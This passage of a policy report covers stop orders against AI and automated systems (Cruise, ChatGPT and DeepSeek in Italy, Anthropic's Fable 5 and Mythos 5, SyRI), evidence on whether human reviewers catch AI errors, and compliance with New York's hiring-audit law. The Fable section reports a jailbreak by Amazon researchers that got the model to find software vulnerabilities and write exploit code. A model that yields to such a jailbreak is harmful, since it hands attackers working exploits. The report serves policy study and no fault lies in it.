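| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's warning to officials, 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 1 | Export controls | Both models; all users worldwide | 1 July 2026, after 19 days |
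| SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system | Lawsuit, March 2018 | 5 February 2020 | About 680 | Human-rights judgment | The whole system; residents of the areas it screened | Never |

The starting dates are debatable. California's DMV had asked Cruise on 18 August 2023 to halve its fleet, and counting from then would make the delay 67 days.

All five cases ended in an order to stop, so they cannot show how often a warning leads to one. Nobody keeps a list of the warnings that authorities did not act on. Utah's refusal to suspend Doctronic's pilot is known because the medical board put its request in writing and the state published a reply. The table would look the same whether authorities had acted on five of five serious warnings or five of 500. The cases mainly show what delayed each halt and what happened afterwards.

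### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her too. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording.

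Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but had internet problems. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm did not conclude that staff had meant to deceive the DMV. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the national road-safety regulator, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

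The DMV got the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits 11 days later. Half of the delay had passed before the department had this evidence, which was the most important. Its main stated reasons for the suspension were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise could still test cars in California with a human at the wheel. It paused its driverless cars in other states two days after the order, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. The fix did not restore the DMV's trust, and the suspension had no end date. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

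The halt probably did passengers little harm, because San Francisco still had taxis, buses and the driverless cars of Cruise's competitor Waymo. It harmed Cruise far more, though much of that harm resulted from how the company had dealt with officials.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

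Besides the leak, the Garante's reasons were that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. It also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy the next day.

On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI posted a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI could act quickly because it knew from the list what it had to do, but the harder question of whether the training had been lawful remained under investigation until December 2024.

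*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined how Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT affected programmers' output. It compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who shared code on GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks, which may explain part of the recovery.

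The two economists later repeated the analysis with more than 36,000 users and got a more mixed result. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. It is therefore unclear whether the halt reduced programmers' output overall, and the studies did not measure its effects on other users.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, responded very differently when the Garante asked it on 28 January 2025 what data it collected and where it stored them. It replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores on 29 January. The Garante called the answer wholly unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

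Removing an app from a store does not delete it from phones that already have it or shut down the company's website. Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2025 over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly about false answers, which suggests that people in Italy could still use it. The Garante had acted within two days, but DeepSeek had no office in the EU and denied that the Garante had any power over it.

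### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials referred him to the treasury secretary, whom he told the same day.

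The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the government had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* repeats a White House official's remark to Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

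The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national could use either of two Anthropic models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) had set up a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

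#### The stated reason

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Reuters (cited in Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics.

Anthropic later tested how dangerous the jailbreak was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried, including several much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day.

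If that is right, the halt prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic chose the tests, and it had a great deal to lose. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot say whether the expected harm exceeded the cost of the halt.

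#### The effect on customers

The company told users, in a notice reproduced by 9to5Mac, that Fable sessions already under way would end with an error and new ones would run on an older model. Software that businesses had connected directly to Fable would also receive errors until someone switched it to another model.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes tools for lawyers, said this was not good enough. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models for safety, so the order also interrupted an outside check on the risk that worried the government.

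Most customers could switch to an older model, so the halt was much less costly than a complete shutdown of Anthropic's service would have been. No one has published an estimate of the total loss.

The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable returned the next day. It came back with a new filter that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests to write and debug code more often, so users still face some disruption.

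#### The procedure

Some of the order's critics think the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, including Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government still had not published its framework for early access to new models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

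The framework is officially voluntary. The executive order behind it, signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, says it creates no mandatory licensing. But two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an earlier Center for American Progress article by Conner, argues that companies had learned what could happen if they refused. Kessler similarly told members of Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the order the mandatory approval system the president had ruled out.

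Secrecy made it harder to rule out a grudge as the motive for the order. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*” notes that nobody had explained why the order singled out Anthropic, and that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing its concerns. An official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached Mythos's level. That reason is plausible, but an anonymous remark to a journalist does not adequately replace a written finding.

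Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally take part in the decision. The Commerce Department can skip that step when it sends an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence.

The legal basis is doubtful too. Export law covers the release of technology to foreigners, and a person who types a question into Fable never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. The government could reply that foreign companies can extract some of Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument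 weak because the rules already exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more generous to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggests that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could count as controlled technology. That argument would support a ban on particular outputs better than a ban on all foreign users.

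Legion's lawsuit might have settled the question, but the company dropped it once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Short halts can escape judicial review this way, because the reason to sue disappears before a judge can rule.

Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. Such a law need not delay an emergency order. California's driverless-car rules let officials act first and give the company a hearing within weeks. The same arrangement would have let the government halt Fable on the same Friday evening.

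### A court ends SyRI

The Dutch government built SyRI to find people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. At the request of a city or agency, it combined work, housing, debt, benefit and other records, and flagged addresses for investigation. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, warned in 2014 that the list of permitted data was so broad that it was hard to think of any data it left out, but the government went ahead. A group of civil-rights organisations sued in March 2018, and two well-known writers joined them.

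On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that it had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

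The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, which would have been almost impossible without the records. The state's secrecy counted against it, whereas secrecy had helped the prosecution in the Post Office trials.

Stopping SyRI did little to weaken fraud detection. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had not uncovered any new fraud, and ordinary inspectors were still working. The government did not appeal the ruling. But a court can only strike down the law before it, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider data-sharing law that opponents call "Super SyRI".

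Twenty-two months is a long time for people under suspicion, and the first warning came almost four years before the lawsuit. A judge can order an interim halt in urgent cases but usually needs some evidence of imminent harm, and SyRI's secrecy made that evidence hard to get.

### Copies, shared models and borders

Fable and ChatGPT could be switched off because they ran on computers that their providers controlled. DeepSeek gave up that control over its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days before Italy's order, when it published the model's weights. These are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone with suitable computers could use them to run it. Smaller versions could run on an ordinary laptop.

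No authority can recall those files, because nobody has a list of who holds them, but a regulator can still order a known user to stop. If a hospital ran R1 on its own machines, a regulator could inspect the hospital and ban that use, which would protect the patients. This works badly against criminals because they do not tell regulators what software they run. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue on broader grounds that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, though they think the United States could regulate it better at home.

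A hosted model has the opposite problem. It is easy to stop, but hard to stop for only some people. The Fable order was aimed at foreigners and prompted by a worry about hacking, but Americans lost the model too, as did lawyers and anyone else who used it for unrelated work.

Providers could make narrower halts possible by preparing for them. If Anthropic had been able to block cybersecurity requests separately, or confirm which business customers were American, the government could have ordered a narrower halt. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. But this would require collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, so blocking specific functions seems better than blocking users by nationality.

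Borders limit some governments much more than others. Italy could halt ChatGPT only in Italy, and people there could get around the block by connecting through another country. The United States could halt Fable everywhere because, as Tech Policy Press explains, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI usually host their models on American servers, which users abroad access remotely. The University of Surrey reports that users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning, and recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

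A British hospital that depended on an American model would therefore need protection from two opposite risks. Its own regulator might be unable to make the provider fix a dangerous fault, and a foreign government might switch the model off while it was working properly at the hospital.

### When nobody can do the work without it

Passengers in San Francisco could take a taxi, and Dutch cities still had inspectors. A halt would be much harder if an organisation had arranged all its work around the system.

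The Change Healthcare outage gives some idea of the harm that stopping a system can do, although the software was not AI and criminals caused the halt. The company handled a large share of the payment claims that American hospitals send to insurers, and in February 2024 it disconnected its systems after a ransomware attack. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the following month, and 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. Hospitals could submit claims in other ways, but many found it difficult to switch. The association was asking the government for help at the time, so it had reason to emphasise the damage.

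Staff may still be there but have lost some of their skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

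The study did not randomly assign clinics to use AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. But if the effect is real, a halt would leave patients with worse care than they had before clinics adopted the AI. The authority would have to count that loss among the harms of stopping the system, and the loss would grow the longer the system had been in use.

A regulator could test how prepared an organisation is by making it work without the system for a day. The invented clinic would process its prescription renewals by hand while somebody counted how many patients were still waiting that evening. The clinic could do this on a quiet day with extra doctors on call, when discovering a staff shortage would be much safer than during a real stop order.

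## Do qualified human reviewers catch the errors?

Stop orders are rare, so the main safeguard is usually a qualified person who approves or rejects what the system produces. Medical boards hold that person responsible for the result. This safeguard works only if the reviewer notices mistakes. Utah's agreement rates cannot show whether its doctors catch them, because a doctor who approved everything would have the same agreement rate with a good system as with a bad one.

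### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can test reviewers by giving them deliberately wrong advice. They look for two kinds of automation bias, which psychologists first described in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. A doctor makes an error of commission if she follows the software's advice to renew a prescription despite a dangerous potassium result in front of her. She makes an error of omission if she never looks for the result because the software raised no alert.

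A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to judge its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

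| Result | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. But no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice. Even a doctor who rejected a wrong answer would have scored lower if they then failed to find the right one alone. The trial shows that trained doctors did much worse when the advice was bad, but not how much of the loss came from believing it.

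*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which suggests that trusting an AI tool can make reviewers much less accurate when it is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. No hospital should buy a tool that is wrong that often, but rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because readers would have less reason to be suspicious.

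### Evidence that reviewers can resist bad advice

Reviewers' results can look much better in experiments with real AI errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. Pathologists did worse by adopting the AI's mistake in only 12 readings.

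That is a tenth of the readings in which the AI was wrong. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they would presumably have got some of those readings wrong without AI too. The harm was small mainly because the AI was usually right.

Another randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments of real patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors who had no chatbot. This similarity is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the doctors would have spotted a serious mistake.

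In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 65 per cent of these (95 per cent interval 51 to 78). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, a citation that looks relevant seems to be a poor reason for a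 reviewer to check an answer less carefully.

### How far a day's attention goes

Suppose a doctor must review 300 AI outputs in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If 2 per cent of the outputs are wrong, she will see six errors a day. If she catches half of them, she will miss three a day, or 600 over 200 working days.

The number of errors that pass is:

cases × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

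| AI error rate | Reviewer's detection rate | Errors per day | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2% | 80% | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

All these figures are invented. The last row shows what could happen if a reviewer becomes less attentive once errors are rare. Patients are still much safer than in the first row, almost entirely because the AI is better. The doctor now catches about one error every eight days, in roughly 2,400 reviews, and her employer may question whether the reviews are worth paying for.

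Reviewers also reject correct outputs. In the first row, 294 of the day's outputs are right. If the doctor wrongly overrides 3 per cent of them, she makes about nine mistaken overrides, compared with three useful ones. Whether her review does more good than harm then depends on the consequences of an override. Asking for another blood test may do little harm, but refusing a patient her heart drug could be as bad as the errors the doctor is there to catch.

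### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna's review process left doctors almost no time to check claims. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare each claim with a list of the tests it accepted for each illness. If the two did not match, the system marked the claim for denial and passed it to a company doctor to sign.

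Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 8,000 hours at 96 seconds each, which is about two months of full-time work for 25 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

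Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed vitamin D deficiency in one patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PxDx denial, so it would rarely have learned of such mistakes from its customers.

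Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In July 2023, according to AIS Health's *News Briefs*, it added that PxDx sped up payments for cheap, common procedures, that the system automatically paid the "vast majority" of claims, and that patients had already received treatment when it processed their claims. Those three points could all be true even if no doctor had properly considered the 300,000 denied claims.

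Patients sued Cigna, which denied in its answer to the court that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary (Cigna, 2025). PxDx is much simpler than modern AI, but a more sophisticated system would have had the same problem if doctors approved its output without reading it.

Cigna also argued that because its doctors operated the PxDx system, it had followed its health plans, which required a medical director to decide what was necessary. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let part of the case continue but dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not handled their claims.

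The judge has not decided whether Cigna broke the law. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a timetable that would have them still arguing in March 2027 about whether the case could cover other patients (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to review and decide any question of medical necessity (Brown and Grimm, *Healthcare AI 2025*, 2025). The law appears to cover reviews after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that the patient had already had the test. A health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

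The law gives regulators a clear case against a doctor who never opens the file. It will be harder to apply to a doctor who opens each file for ten seconds and almost always agrees with the software, because it does not say how long a review must take.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a requirement for human review can do harm if it makes people comfortable with a system they would otherwise reject. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and related documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

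Green thinks all three approaches to human oversight fail. An agency can avoid a ban on fully automated decisions by adding someone to click "approve". Letting people override the algorithm often makes decisions worse. Judges in several parts of the United States overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Policies that require meaningful oversight do not define it, and they rely partly on explanations of the algorithm's output, which can make people trust wrong advice more.

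Green's second step is political. When the public objects that an algorithm makes mistakes, the agency promises that an official will check its output. This seems to answer the objection, so the agency keeps the algorithm. If the official cannot spot the mistakes, people suffer the same errors as before, and critics find it harder to get the algorithm withdrawn.

Green's best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises those same concerns about errors and bias.

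Some of the evidence on human discretion is favorable. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. A reviewer who catches three of six mistakes is worth having if the agency would otherwise use the algorithm with no reviewer, but it is hard to know how often governments would have dropped an algorithm if they could not promise human review.

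Green would keep reviewers but require an agency to publish evidence that they improve decisions, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. Oakland already requires a written case and a public vote for surveillance technology. Green's proposal would add a test of whether, for example, officers notice when a plate reader has misread a number.

### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers who cannot prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

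One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had put off fixing a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks.

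Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. Someone in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault, as another of her examples shows. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

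Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the companies behind the system blamed its users. The detectives should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

If a doctor with 300 outputs to approve misses three errors a day, a licensing board can discipline her for each one, although the hospital set her workload and the provider wrote the software. The board would have to look at her working conditions to judge her fairly, but it may have no power over the people who set them.

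### What may help reviewers

A reviewer clearly cannot read a file in 1.2 seconds, but the evidence that more time would help reviewers catch errors is weaker than one might expect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology images, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Automation bias occurred only about 7 per cent of the time, so there may have been too few cases to detect a difference in frequency.

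Reviewers could also form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this helped. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also worked this way, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion. So the order may matter less than it seems, at least when the AI is usually right.

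Independent judgement also takes more time. If a doctor needs four minutes to decide a case without the AI's answer, they can handle 120 cases a day instead of 300. To save time, the hospital could hide the AI's answer in only a random tenth of the 300 cases. Those 30 would take two hours, leaving 80 seconds for each of the other 270. The hospital would also learn how often its doctors disagree with the AI when they haven't seen its answer.

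Planting deliberate errors could keep reviewers alert and measure their performance. Airports already do this by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A hospital could plant one false output a day and remove it once the doctor responds. A doctor who caught 50 of 100 planted errors would have a true detection rate of roughly 40 to 60 per cent. The experiments described above used planted errors only to measure performance, so they do not show whether planting them routinely makes reviewers more careful.

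There is stronger evidence for warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 72 doctors with AI training, who diagnosed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

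That is a useful gain, but the doctors may just have been following a second AI model. Other models may also be better at spotting errors planted by a researcher than errors they would have made themselves.

Explaining an AI's advice does not always help reviewers catch its errors. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians which parts of an image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce that loss (*From model failure to system harm*).

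Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that effective oversight requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to intervene. Without that control, a reviewer creates only an illusion of human oversight. They base this argument on how oversight works, not on a trial comparing reviewers with more and less authority. Formal authority is not enough, since the judges in Green's examples had plenty of it and often used it badly.

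Reviewers may also be afraid to use their authority to override the system. At naviHealth, staff who strayed too far from the algorithm's predictions reportedly risked discipline. An outside body could check for this by asking how often each reviewer overrode the system and what happened to those who did so most often.

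## Do organisations carry out the duties placed on them?

A law requiring hospitals to record how often their reviewers override an AI system would help only if hospitals complied. Few duties concerning AI have been in force long enough for anyone to check compliance. New York City's Local Law 144 is an exception. Enforced since July 2023, it requires employers to publish audits of the AI tools they use in hiring, and both academics and state auditors have looked for these audits.

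### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's law on automated hiring and promotion tools and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer may not use an automated tool to assess candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it. These duties fall on the employer that deploys the tool, not on the provider that built it.

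The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 45 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.9. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

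Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking anti-discrimination laws. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, so employers would buy fairer ones. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and applicants cannot sue under the law.

A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DCWP's rules limit this to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore buy the same CV-scoring software and have different duties. The law applies to a company that gives the score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each, but not to one that gives the score 30 per cent and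 the other two 35 per cent each.

The research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the draft rules defined the tools too narrowly. A bigger problem is that each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and applicants cannot see the weights.

### The search for 391 employers' audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

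A missing report does not prove a violation, although these numbers look very bad. The paper lists seven possible explanations for a missing report, with different legal consequences.

| Why the students might have found nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
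| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It had an audit done but kept the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". If only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 reports would mean nearly all of those 20 had complied. If 300 did, 94 per cent of those had not complied. Nobody outside the companies knows how many used one. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the study, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

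Some employers probably hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Not publishing can be a rational choice. At $1,500 a day, a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, so an employer that saw a 1 per cent chance of paying the maximum would expect to lose about $5,500. Publishing a low ratio could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more.

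The law did change what some employers do. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly those employers' recruiters choose, which no law requires employers to publish.

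### What the published audits contain

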